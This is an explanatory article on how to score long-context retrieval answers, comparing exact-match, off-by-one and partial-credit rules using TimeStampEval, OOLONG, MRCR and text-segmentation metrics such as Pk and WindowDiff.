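# Exact Matches, Off-by-One Errors and Misses in Scoring Language-Model Retrieval

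## What counts as an exact match, an off-by-one error and a miss

In long-context retrieval, a language model has to find a particular piece of information in a long text, called the context, that it receives along with a request. The context can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as a single unit. The query is the part of the prompt that specifies what to find, and the target is the passage in the context that fits the query.

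Some requests ask for a location, such as where a quotation occurs in the transcript of a debate. A model may give the right start and end, a start that is one sentence off, or a passage from a different hour. An all-or-nothing score, also called binary accuracy, is 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else, so an answer that is one sentence off scores the same as one from the wrong hour. Evaluators who object to this can give partial credit for close answers or report how often each kind of answer occurs. The choice depends first on what "close" means, and then partly on what a close answer shows about the model.

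### Answers that are facts and answers that are places

The best-known retrieval test is the needle in a haystack, in which the tester puts a short statement somewhere in a long stretch of other text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of synthetic tests from the chip company Nvidia, places statements such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" among essays or repeated filler sentences. It then asks the model for the number and checks whether the expected number appears in the output. The number is arbitrary and has no neighbouring answers, so a model that outputs 12346 has probably copied a digit wrongly; it has not looked one step too far along in the text.

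Ordinary question answering is scored the same way. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, used string matching to score two question-answering tasks from RULER and exact match to score multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels.

A wrong figure can be close to the right one by coincidence. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) asked a range of models three factual questions as a control before turning to timestamps. One was about the grant funding to combat the opioid crisis. The transcript gives the right figure, $8.6 billion, in a single sentence, but it mentions a different figure, $9.4 billion in rescissions (cancellations of spending), eight times. Every model that got the question wrong answered $9.4 billion. That figure differs from the right one by less than a tenth, but it comes from other sentences about a different matter.

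An answer can be "one step away" from the target in a natural sense only when the possible answers come in an order, as timestamps, line numbers and list positions do. Sentence 501 follows sentence 500, for example, so an evaluator can count the steps between the answer and the target.

In some tasks, the query gives a position and the answer is text. In OpenAI-MRCR, another task on the Stanford leaderboard, a long conversation contains several identical requests, for example for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the second such poem with a given code in front of it. A model that returns the third poem is off by one position, but the scoring program measures only how closely the returned text resembles the second poem, and the score is 0 if the code is missing. The model therefore gets credit only for wording the two poems happen to share.

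### The TimeStampEval task

McCammon, an independent researcher, built TimeStampEval for an automated podcast that inserts recorded speeches from the US Congress into a narrated script. The podcast software has to find the stretch of audio that matches a given quotation. The main context is the transcript of a House of Representatives session on 11 June 2025 that lasted just over four hours. AssemblyAI, a commercial speech-to-text service, split the recording into 2,772 sentences and gave each a start and end time in milliseconds. Together, the sentences and timestamps come to about 120,000 tokens.

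The query quotes a passage of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 consecutive sentences. The correct answer is two numbers, the start time of the passage's first sentence and the end time of its last. Both numbers appear in the context beside their sentences, so the model only has to find the passage and copy them.

McCammon ran the task in two versions, one with verbatim quotations and one with quotations whose wording differs slightly from the transcript's, as it would if they came from an edited written record. McCammon calls the verbatim version "exact match", which is confusing because the term also describes an answer with the same start and end as the target. A model can therefore miss on an exact-match task. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends ordinary string search, which is cheaper and more accurate than a language model, and uses the verbatim version as a baseline for comparing models and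 prompts.

For each of the five lengths, McCammon drew 12 non-overlapping passages, four from each third of the transcript, and sent each passage to the model three times, each time with a fresh context. That makes 5 × 12 × 3 = 180 trials per condition. The paper's design tables also give 180, though its opening summary gives 540. The verbatim task has three conditions, which differ in the layout of the transcript and in whether the query comes before or after it, so there were 540 trials per model. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, all with reasoning switched on, meaning that they could generate intermediate text before answering. All six date from 2025, and their scores are no guide to how later models would perform.

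The 180 trials use only 60 passages, each tried three times. The three tries at a passage are not independent, because whatever makes the passage hard is there each time. In one condition, GPT-5 failed all three tries at a single sentence, a stock formula members use to ask permission to address the House for one minute. A difference of three trials between two conditions can therefore come from one hard passage.

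### Three classes of answer

McCammon sorts answers by how many sentences their boundaries are from the target's. An exact match starts and ends in the right place. An off-by-one error starts or ends exactly one sentence away from the right place. Any other answer is a miss, and McCammon's table of error sizes lists misses as "major shifts" of two sentences or more. "Near miss" is a broader term for any wrong answer that is close to the right one by some stated measure, and the off-by-one error is the narrowest kind.

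There are four ways for one boundary to be off by one. A start that is too early takes in an extra sentence before the passage, and a start that is too late drops the passage's first sentence. An end that is too early drops the last sentence, and an end that is too late adds the one after it. Suppose that the target is sentences 500 to 502:

| Answer | Start error | End error | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
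| 500–502 | 0 | 0 | exact match |
| 499–502 | −1 | 0 | off by one: start too early |
| 501–502 | +1 | 0 | off by one: start too late |
| 500–501 | 0 | −1 | off by one: end too early |
| 500–503 | 0 | +1 | off by one: end too late |
| 501–503 | +1 | +1 | off by one at both boundaries |
| 501–507 | +1 | +5 | unclear |
| 640–642 | +140 | +140 | miss |

McCammon's example is a passage from a speech against a bill on the local affairs of Washington, D.C. The passage starts at 7,544,330 milliseconds, but the model answered 7,558,890. This start is one sentence too late, so the answer leaves out the passage's opening sentence. McCammon notes the omission but mistakenly describes the start as one sentence too early. Such an omission matters more in a finished podcast than in a search tool operated by a person.

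Errors of one step can differ widely in duration, because steps are counted in sentences. In the example, the start is off by one sentence, which lasts 14.56 seconds. The sentence after the passage is "And I yield back", so an end one sentence too late would have been off by only 1.2 seconds.

The unit also depends on the speech-to-text software. McCammon warns that AssemblyAI's sentence splits are sometimes coarse or misplaced, and in this passage the software wrongly split a sentence in two at the full stop in "D.C." A reader would count five sentences in the passage, but the transcript has six. An answer that stopped at "D.C." would be off by one by the transcript's count, though it would end partway through the speaker's sentence.

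When the target passage is a single sentence, an off-by-one error in one boundary can only add the sentence before or after it, because moving the start later or the end earlier would put the start after the end. If both boundaries shift by one sentence in the same direction, the answer is the neighbouring sentence and shares nothing with the target. The same shift on a ten-sentence passage is also labelled "off by one", but it keeps nine of the ten target sentences.

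### What the definition leaves open

McCammon's definition of an off-by-one error is clearest when only one of an answer's two boundaries is wrong. If one boundary is off by a single sentence and the other is far off, as in the answer 501–507 above, the class depends on which of McCammon's wordings one follows. The glossary and the section that introduces the error both describe a "start or end" shifted by exactly one sentence, which would make 501–507 an off-by-one error. The setup of the six-model run mentions off-by-one errors in "start, end, or both", which settles how to class 501–503 but not 501–507. In the table of error sizes, off-by-one answers have "boundaries" shifted by exactly one sentence and major shifts have boundaries shifted by two or more, and 501–507 has one boundary of each sort.

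The counts in each row of that table add up to 180, so McCammon must have put any mixed answer into one class or the other. The paper includes no scoring code and no rule for such cases.

McCammon writes that in each of GPT-5's three failures on the stock formula, "at least one of its timestamps was only off by one", and reports elsewhere that GPT-5 reaches essentially 100% at every passage length once off-by-one answers count as correct. The three failures make up 8.3% of GPT-5's 36 trials at that length, so if the claim of 100% covers this condition, McCammon must have counted them as off by one. The words "at least one" then suggest the looser reading, on which a single near boundary is enough. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, though, because the claim comes in a passage mainly about other layouts, and the other timestamp may have been right or one sentence off in all three cases.

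Under the looser reading, 501–507 is an off-by-one error, but 500–507 is a miss because neither of its boundaries is wrong by exactly one, even though it has the same end and a more accurate start. A stricter rule avoids this inconsistency by requiring both boundaries to be within one sentence of the target. It makes more sense for anyone repeating the test, but nothing in the paper shows that McCammon used it.

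A model that miscopies a digit may return a time that appears nowhere in the transcript. McCammon defines all three classes by shifts of whole sentences and has no separate class for invalid times. Since every trial falls into one of the three, such an answer presumably counts as a miss, even if it is wrong by only a few milliseconds.

### From counts to percentages

Before the six-model run, McCammon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, without reasoning, on eight prompt layouts. One layout put the query first, followed by the transcript in JSON, the structured data format that AssemblyAI supplies. Of the 180 answers with this layout, 150 were exact, 20 were off by one and 10 were misses.

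The all-or-nothing score is the share of exact answers, 150/180, or 83.3%. McCammon also computes an adjusted accuracy, which counts off-by-one answers as correct:

(exact + off by one) / all answers = (150 + 20) / 180 = 94.4%

Both figures are based on the same 180 answers, and the 11.1-point difference between them comes from the 20 off-by-one errors, which were two-thirds of the model's 30 wrong answers. The all-or-nothing score alone would be the same if all 30 had pointed to distant parts of the debate. Another of the eight layouts also produced 150 exact answers, but it had 23 off-by-one errors and 7 misses, for an adjusted accuracy of 96.1%.

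The doubt about mixed answers affects only the adjusted accuracy. The exact-match rate is 83.3% under either rule, because an answer with any wrong boundary is not exact. The adjusted accuracy is 94.4% if McCammon used the stricter rule. If McCammon used the looser rule, some of the 20 off-by-one answers may have had one boundary far from the target, and a stricter count would put the adjusted accuracy between 83.3% and 94.4%.

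### Earlier remarks without counts

Other researchers had noticed errors of this kind before. McCammon quotes two such remarks and points out that neither comes with a measured frequency.

The earlier remark is from Hsieh and colleagues, who studied the errors of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. In the hardest version of their needle test, the haystack was made entirely of other needles, each pairing a key with a value, and the model had to return the value for one given key. With contexts of 256,000 tokens, Yi's score fell by about 40 points as the number of distracting needles increased until they filled the haystack. Hsieh and colleagues report that Yi often returned values "from the vicinity of the target", and take this as a sign that the model found the approximate region but could not pick out the exact key. They do not define the vicinity or count the cases.

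Their observation also qualifies the distinction between facts and places. The answer in that test is a fact, but when the whole context is a list of keys and values, an evaluator may be able to trace a wrong value back to its entry and measure how far that entry is from the target. Hsieh and colleagues' scoring checks only for the right value, so it discards that information.

The other remark is from *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), which tested models through one long conversation with overlapping tasks. In the Quotes task, the model receives a quotation from a well-known author and an instruction to append it to its *n*th response, counting from then. The most common failure was a miscount, "usually resulting in an off-by-one error". *Beyond Prompts* does not report how many errors "usually" refers to, but each run repeated each task three times, so no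 one model can have made many. Models that mark the limits of messages with special tokens had the most trouble counting messages, and Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspect that such tokens are rare in the training data.

This is weaker evidence about retrieval than the observation on Yi. In the Quotes task, the model has to count turns in its own future output to reach the right one, whereas in TimeStampEval the timestamps are printed in the context and no counting is necessary. A model may also miscount turns simply because it is unclear whether its reply to the instruction counts as the first response.

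## The case for counting only exact answers

In a fully automated podcast, the software cuts the audio at the start and end times the model returns, and nobody listens to the clip before it goes out. If the start is one sentence late, the clip omits the quotation's first sentence, and if the end is one sentence late, it includes a remark the script did not call for. An evaluator who counts only exact answers treats both clips as failures because someone would have to recut them.

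### When software acts on the answer

In McCammon's example from the D.C. debate, the clip would keep five of the six sentences but lose the speaker's main objection. In the sentence that the model left out, the speaker calls the substance of the bill irrelevant, because Congress has no justification for legislating on local D.C. matters, and then offers to discuss it briefly. The clip would contain only that brief discussion.

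In code editing, an error of one line can break a program. If a model tells an editing tool to replace lines 40 to 52 when the right lines are 41 to 53, the tool wrongly deletes line 40 and leaves line 53 in place. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of such mismatches using 640 edits to 224 Python files, each with a known correct result. Althoubi added or removed lines above each edit's target but left the line numbers in the edit unchanged. After a shift of one line, none of the edits by line number produced the correct file, and 99.1% corrupted the file without any error message.

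Althoubi created the mismatch on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how often models get a line number wrong. *To Diff or Not to Diff* (2026) provides some evidence on that. Edits that relied on line numbers were far less accurate than edits in which the model wrote out the full code, even when every line of the input had its number printed on it. The timestamps in TimeStampEval are similarly printed beside their sentences. The developers of an editing model for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, changed its output format partly because of line-number errors. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that off-by-one line numbers became rarer in preliminary experiments when every edit had to include at least one line to delete.

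### How far one step is

The size of an off-by-one error depends on the length of the target. One measure of it is the overlap between the answer and the target, the number of sentences they share divided by the number they cover together. Researchers who search videos for particular moments apply the same ratio to durations and call it intersection over union.

Take a target of *n* sentences:

- If the answer adds one sentence, the two spans share all *n* sentences and together cover *n* + 1. The overlap is *n*/(*n* + 1).
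- If the answer drops one sentence, the spans share *n* − 1 sentences and together cover *n*. The overlap is (*n* − 1)/*n*.
- If the whole answer slides by one sentence, it loses a sentence at one end and gains one at the other. The spans share *n* − 1 sentences and together cover *n* + 1, so the overlap is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

For the five passage lengths in TimeStampEval, this gives:

| Sentences in target | One added | One dropped | Slid by one |
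|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | not possible | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A one-sentence answer shifted by one sentence has an overlap of 0 with the correct answer, the same as an answer from a different hour. With ten-sentence answers, the same shift leaves an overlap of 0.82. McCammon reports an off-by-one rate for single sentences but does not separate shifted answers from those that also include a neighbouring sentence.

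A high overlap doesn't make an answer usable, either. The D.C. clip has an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83 (0.80 when measured in milliseconds). The 13-line edit to lines 40 to 52 is off by one line, so its overlap is 12/14, or 0.86, but the resulting file is wrong.

### Tolerances and padded answers

An evaluator who gives credit for close answers has to choose a tolerance, the largest distance from the target that still earns credit. *TimeScope* (2025), which deals with finding moments in long videos, reports the share of answers with an overlap of at least 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 instead of choosing one threshold. If we apply these thresholds to sentence counts, an answer shifted by one sentence passes 0.3 when the target has at least two sentences, 0.5 when it has at least three, and 0.7 when it has at least six. Whether a shifted five-sentence answer counts as correct therefore depends on which threshold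 the evaluator picked.

Whether an answer passes an overlap threshold can also depend on small details of the rule. A three-sentence answer shifted by one sentence has an overlap of exactly 0.5, which is enough for TimeScope's middle threshold. The same answer would fail under the definition in *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which requires an overlap *larger* than the threshold. Exact scoring avoids these choices and the similar ones in partial-credit formulas, although the evaluator still has to choose a unit and trust the answer key.

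A loose tolerance can also reward answers that are too long. Yuan and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the query and always returns the whole video. On ActivityNet Captions, a standard set of videos with described moments, it matched the best systems of the time at an overlap threshold of 0.3. The overlap between a whole video and a moment within it is the moment's share of the video. For 40% of the dataset's queries, the moment takes up more than 30% of the video, so the baseline gets credit for them. Under exact scoring, it would get credit only when the target was the whole video.

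Text answers can also be padded. If a grader accepts any answer that contains the right one, a model can list several names and get credit if one is right. Such a grader also accepts an answer that rejects the right name. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which would count as correct if the right answer were Edward Hopper.

This objection is weaker against McCammon's adjusted accuracy, because its tolerance is only one sentence. A model that returned the whole transcript would score 0. Some padding would still help, though. A model that always added one sentence at each end of the correct quotation would have an exact-match rate of 0% and an adjusted accuracy of 100%. If the quotation were one sentence long, two of the three sentences in the clip would be unwanted.

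Exact scoring is also cheap, since a program only has to compare two numbers with the answer key. When answers are free text, the usual alternative is to have another language model judge them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) put the price of a simple model judge at about $0.0008 per answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of three such judges differed by 0.016 to 0.021 on average between two runs on the same answers, whereas exact matching gives the same result every time. These are reasons to avoid model judges, but they have little force against counting off-by-one answers, because counting the sentences between two timestamps is also simple arithmetic and gives the same result on every run.

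### When a person checks the result

The main reply to the strict view is that how much a near miss matters depends on how the answer is used. McCammon accepts that off-by-one answers may be good enough when a person reviews the result, as in interactive search tools and compliance audits. Someone who opens a four-hour recording one sentence too late is already at the right speech and can move the start back in seconds. If the answer points to a different hour, the reviewer has to start the search again. For this reviewer, the 94.4% adjusted accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the JSON test is a better guide than its 83.3% exact-match rate.

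A single field, such as auditing, can need both standards. McCammon also lists regulatory compliance among the uses that require exact timestamps. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different stages of the work. An auditor looking for a passage can tolerate a start that is one sentence off, but a clip filed as evidence should not be missing its first sentence.

Developers can also design automated systems so that near misses do less harm. Althoubi compared edits by line number with edits that quote the code to be replaced. If the tool cannot find the quoted code, it rejects the edit, and the model can try again. When the quotation had to match exactly, no edits went wrong silently, but only 17.6% succeeded after Althoubi reindented or moved the code. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7% but caused silent errors in 2.3% of cases.

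Podcast software could make a similar check by comparing the quotation with the sentences between the two returned times, which would reveal a missing first sentence. The near miss would still be unacceptable as a finished clip, but the software could catch the error before the audience heard it.

### A cheaper way to get exact boundaries

The strict standard is easier to defend if finding exact answers takes little computation. McCammon's two-stage method considerably reduces the computation needed for quotations whose wording differs slightly from the transcript's. Ordinary software first searches the transcript for similar text, then a language model reads only the passages it finds and returns the start and end times.

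The first stage uses RapidFuzz, a library that scores how similar two strings are. After removing trivial differences such as "Mr. Speaker" from the quotation, the program searches in two ways. It compares the quotation with each sentence of the transcript and keeps up to three sentences that score above 70%. It also joins the whole transcript into one string and looks for the best-matching stretch, which works better for short or fragmentary quotations. McCammon found by trial and error that each search alone failed on some quotations.

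The program then adds several sentences of context around each match, in case the match is near one edge of the passage, and merges any snippets that overlap. The model receives at most four snippets, with their timestamps. The snippets total about 20 sentences on average, compared with 2,772 in the full transcript.

McCammon tested the method on altered versions of the 60 passages from the verbatim task. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. McCammon gives two sets of results for the full-transcript condition without explaining why they differ, so the table includes both.

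| Model | Full transcript, first set | Full transcript, second set | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.8 | 84.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70.6 | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 82.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.1 | 41.1 | 90.0 |

McCammon uses the second set to calculate gains of 4 to 49 percentage points. The first set would give gains of 7 to 44 points. By either calculation, every model improved, and the weakest improved most. The average response time fell from 16.1 to 8.1 seconds, and the average cost per correct answer fell from $0.0547 to $0.0045.

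These differences add up when a podcast episode contains several clips. If an episode had ten clips and errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Flash would get all ten exactly right 14% or 27% of the time with the full transcript, depending on the set of results. With snippets, it would do so 80% of the time.

McCammon doesn't report how many of the remaining errors were off by one. But two models made no errors, so the string search must have included the target in the snippets for every passage. The other models' errors therefore came from reading the snippets. The search was also fairly easy, because the altered quotations were on average 91% similar to the originals. A looser paraphrase would be harder to find by comparing strings, and if the search finds no candidates, the method returns a failure without querying the model.

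### Right answers in different words

Strict scoring can also reject correct answers, a separate fault that is easy to confuse with its treatment of near misses. Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens when models answer factual questions in their own words. They had two models answer questions from three standard datasets, and human annotators then judged 141 of the answers correct or incorrect.

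Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). Annotators judged 82% of the models' answers correct (115 of 141), while exact match scored only 48% as correct (67 of 141). A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

Exact match was even harsher on a later sample of 384 answers from other systems, where it rejected about 82% of the correct answers and accepted about 1% of the wrong ones. This supports the claim that exact matching rarely credits wrong answers, but it also shows that the method can reject most correct answers.

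The grader was wrong to reject these answers. Some paraphrased the reference answer, while in other cases the reference was partly wrong or the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. An informed person would mark all 48 correct. The same person would agree that a clip missing its first sentence has the wrong start time, and only the amount of credit it deserves would be in dispute. Because Feng and colleagues' 48 answers were correct, the remedy is a better way of comparing answers with the truth rather than credit for near misses.

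The grader's error can also distort comparisons over time. In *SanSi* (2026), one form of training made a model's answers about twice as long. The model's exact-match score fell from 32.5 to 9.6, but a separate grader judged almost the same share of answers correct (37.0% before and 37.5% after). Someone looking only at the exact-match score would have thought the model had got much worse.

Evaluators can often avoid rejecting correct answers without giving up strict scoring. For code, they can compare results instead of text. In *Less Is More* (2026), a model wrote queries for analysing programs, and 26.7% of them matched the reference query exactly, but 43.3% returned the right result. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, reports that exact match had rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had an underscore between the words. Its developers rewrote the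 affected questions with a fixed set of options, reran every model and kept exact match as the scoring rule.

Timestamps largely avoid the problem because the possible answers are printed in the context and there is only one way to write each number. The problem could still arise if a passage occurred twice, as the stock phrases of the House may. A model that returned the second occurrence would have found the queried words but would not match the answer key. In a separate run on ten transcripts, McCammon tried to prevent this by choosing only passages that occur once.

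## The case for partial credit in a single score

In the 1990s, researchers in text segmentation faced the problem of scoring near misses. Their programs marked where the topic changed in a text, such as where one story ended and the next began in a news transcript, and evaluators compared these boundaries with the true ones. If an improved program places its boundaries two sentences from the true ones instead of six, an exact score stays at zero. Advocates of partial credit want a score that falls as the error grows, so that small improvements show and a single number can still rank systems. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have since argued that some apparently sudden gains in ability come from the choice of metric, because exact scores can hide small improvements.

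### Why a near miss counts twice

The usual measures at the time were precision, the share of the program's boundaries that are real, and recall, the share of the real boundaries that the program found. Suppose the topic changes after sentence 10 and the program puts the boundary after sentence 11. This counts as both a false boundary and a missed one, so a single one-sentence error lowers both precision and recall.

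Omitting a boundary lowers only recall. If a text has four boundaries and the program places three correctly and the fourth a sentence late, precision and recall are both 3/4. If it omits the fourth, recall is still 3/4 but precision is 3/3, so the program scores higher by omitting the boundary than by placing it a sentence late.

In *Statistical Models for Text Segmentation* (1999), Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty pointed out that a program whose boundaries are always one sentence off gets lower precision and recall than one that puts a boundary after every sentence. In a text of 20 sentences with one true boundary, the first program scores 0 on both measures, while the second has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/19.

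One remedy is to accept any boundary within a fixed distance of a true one. Beeferman and colleagues found this "too forgiving", because a program that is exactly right should score higher than one that is always close but not exact. The same objection applies to McCammon's adjusted accuracy, which gives 100% both to a model that is always exact and to one that is always one sentence off. A graded score avoids this by giving close answers partial credit.

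### Pk and WindowDiff

Beeferman and colleagues proposed a metric, Pk, that uses pairs of positions a fixed distance *k* apart. For each pair, the evaluator checks whether the true boundaries put both positions in the same segment, and whether the program's boundaries do. Pk is the share of pairs on which the two sets of boundaries disagree, so a perfect score is 0. Beeferman and colleagues measured *k* in words, but the calculation works the same way in sentences.

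They set *k* to half the average length of a true segment. With this choice, a program that marks every possible boundary and one that marks none both score about one half on a long text, so neither strategy gets a good score.

Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, changed the question asked about each pair. Their metric, WindowDiff, compares the *number* of boundaries between the two positions. For a text of *N* sentences:

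WindowDiff = (number of positions *i* from 1 to *N* − *k* at which the true and predicted counts of boundaries between *i* and *i* + *k* differ) / (*N* − *k*)

For example, a text of 20 sentences with one true boundary, after sentence 10, has two segments of 10 sentences each, so *k* is 5. There are 15 pairs to check: sentences 1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on up to 15 and 20. The true boundary separates five of them, from 6 and 11 to 10 and 15.

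- If the program marks no boundary, it is wrong about all five of these pairs. The score is 5/15, or 0.33.
- If the program puts the boundary after sentence 11, it separates the five pairs from 7 and 12 to 11 and 16. It is wrong about only two pairs, 6 and 11, which it should have separated, and 11 and 16, which it should not. The score is 2/15, or 0.13.

Pk and WindowDiff give the same result in both cases, because no pair has more than one boundary between its members. They differ when the program marks two boundaries close together:

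| Program's boundaries | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| After 11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| After 12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After 13 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 10 and after 11 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The last row shows one of the faults that led Pevzner and Hearst to propose WindowDiff. A program that finds the true boundary and adds a false one beside it gets a better Pk than a program that marks a single boundary one sentence late. WindowDiff ranks the second program higher. Pevzner and Hearst argue that this order is better, at least where false boundaries do harm, because the second program correctly marks only one change of topic.

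Pk also penalizes missed boundaries more than false ones. In simulations, Pevzner and Hearst removed each true boundary with a probability of one half, which gave an average Pk of 0.245. When they instead added a false boundary to each segment with the same probability, the average Pk was 0.128. The WindowDiff scores were nearly equal, at 0.245 and 0.240.

### Faults that remain

WindowDiff also has faults. A false boundary gets the same penalty whether it is next to a true one or in the middle of a segment, and Pevzner and Hearst were unsure whether that is desirable. Under both metrics, moving a boundary by *e* sentences typically causes errors on 2*e* pairs, while omitting it causes errors on *k*. A boundary that is off by more than half of *k* therefore scores worse than no boundary, as the table shows for a boundary after sentence 13. When the location of a topic change is uncertain,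 a program may score better by leaving the boundary out.

Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, list further problems. Scores depend strongly on the choice of *k*, which makes them hard to compare. WindowDiff also penalizes errors near the start or end of a text less, because fewer pairs straddle them. If the true boundary in the 20-sentence text came after sentence 2, only two pairs would straddle it, and a program that missed it would score 2/15 instead of 5/15. Evaluators can correct this by padding both ends of the text with *k* extra units.

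Researchers still use the metrics despite these faults. Ghinassi, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation*, counted the metrics used in a sample of work published after 2020. Pk appeared in 15 papers, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) in 11, WindowDiff in 5, and Boundary Similarity, which counts the edits that separate two segmentations, in 3.

Part of the original case for leniency does not apply to timestamps. Human annotators often agree that the topic changes but disagree by a sentence or so about where, and Fournier and Inkpen regard these near misses as a sign that the task is hard, not that the annotators are careless. A program should not lose all credit for differing from one annotator by as much as another annotator would. But a verbatim quotation has a definite first and last sentence, so the case for partial credit in TimeStampEval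 has to rest on the difference between a small error and a large one.

Some researchers now report scores with a tolerance of one unit alongside scores with a tolerance of zero. In *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues look for the points where a text switches between human and machine authorship. They calculate F1 by matching each predicted boundary to at most one true boundary within one sentence of it, and use a tolerance of zero to check for exact matches. Reporting both scores answers the objection to a fixed tolerance, because a program that is always one sentence off scores well only with the one-sentence tolerance. But readers then have to weigh two numbers against each other, and neither distinguishes an error of two sentences from one of two hundred.

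### Partial credit in long-context tests

Current tests of long-context models give partial credit in ways that depend on the form of the answer. For OpenAI-MRCR, the task of reproducing one of several similar texts from a conversation, Mai and Attia name the tool behind the resemblance score: SequenceMatcher, from the Python programming language. SequenceMatcher finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. Its similarity ratio is

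similarity = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of characters in the shared runs and *T* is the total number of characters in the two strings. Identical strings score 1, and strings with no characters in common score 0.

Suppose the right poem is 1,000 characters long, including the required code in front of it. If the model copies it but leaves out the last 100 characters, *M* is 900 and *T* is 1,900, so the score is 1,800/1,900, or about 0.95. If the model instead returns the next poem, also 1,000 characters long, and the shared runs total 200 characters, the score is 400/2,000, or 0.20. A poem of the same length five places further on would also get 0.20 if its shared runs totaled 200 characters.

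The best published scores on this test are now near the maximum. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, gives results for conversations with eight similar pieces of text. The model scored 100.0% on contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on contexts of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

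If OpenAI used the rule above, a score of 100.0% means that almost every response was a perfect copy. The 73.8% score would show only that at least 26.2% of the responses were imperfect, since each can lose at most one point. The share could be much higher if many responses lost only a little.

*OOLONG* (2025), by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, uses a rule based on numerical distance. Many of its questions ask a model to count things in a long text, such as the dice rolls in a transcript of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. If the right number is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, the score is

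score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|

An exact answer gets 1 and an answer that is off by one gets 0.75. The credit falls to 0.56 for an error of two, 0.24 for five and 0.06 for ten. Unlike a fixed tolerance, this scoring always gives a closer answer more credit than a more distant one.

The formula depends on the absolute error, not on the error as a share of the total. A model that counts 4 rolls instead of 3 gets 0.75, as does one that counts 301 instead of 300. A count of 285 instead of 300 is only 5% too low but scores about 0.01. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect a single overlooked roll, but less so if a rough total would do.

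Bertsch and colleagues score lists by the overlap between the model's items and the correct ones, and they require an exact match for labels, dates and user IDs. Exact matching suits user IDs, since an ID with a neighbouring number belongs to a different person. But dates have an order, and a model that answers February 2021 instead of January 2021 gets nothing, while a count that is off by one gets three-quarters of a point.

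The published OOLONG results cover models from 2025, none of which reached 50% on either part of the test with contexts of about 128,000 tokens. The results don't measure how well models perform in late 2026.

### Choosing a distance for timestamps

Neither rule works on a raw timestamp. In McCammon's example from the D.C. debate, the correct start time is 7,544,330 milliseconds, and the model's answer, one sentence later, is 7,558,890. As strings of seven digits, the two share three characters, "75" at the beginning and "0" at the end, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

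The answer 1,544,330 would have only one digit wrong and a similarity of 12/14, or 0.86, but it is 100 minutes too early. String similarity would thus give this answer, which is in the wrong part of the debate, twice the credit of the answer one sentence away.

The OOLONG formula also fails if it is applied directly to milliseconds, because even an error of a tenth of a second would get almost no credit. The model's answer is 14,560 milliseconds late, and 0.75 raised to that power is effectively zero. Before applying the formula, the evaluator has to find the sentence each timestamp belongs to and count how far apart the two sentences are.

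| Start time returned | Error | String similarity | 0.75 per millisecond | 0.75 per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,558,890 | one sentence late | 0.43 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,544,330 | 100 minutes early | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The last column puts the two answers in the right order, assuming that the evaluator either assigns 1,544,330 to whichever sentence was being spoken at that time or rejects it as invalid. The credit is effectively zero in both cases.

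A quotation has two boundaries, so an evaluator could add the distance at the start to the distance at the end. For a target of sentences 500 to 502, the answer 501–502 would get 0.75, and 501–503, which is off by one at both boundaries, would get 0.56. The answer 501–507, which McCammon's definitions leave unclear, would get 0.75⁶, or 0.18. The answer 500–507 would get 0.24 because its start is right. An evaluator who scores distances this way doesn't have to decide which answers to call off-by-one errors.

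Adding distances does not account for the length of the quotation. An extra sentence lowers the score by a quarter of a point whether the target has one sentence or ten. Overlap does account for length, but it is 0 for every answer that shares no sentence with the target, however near it is.

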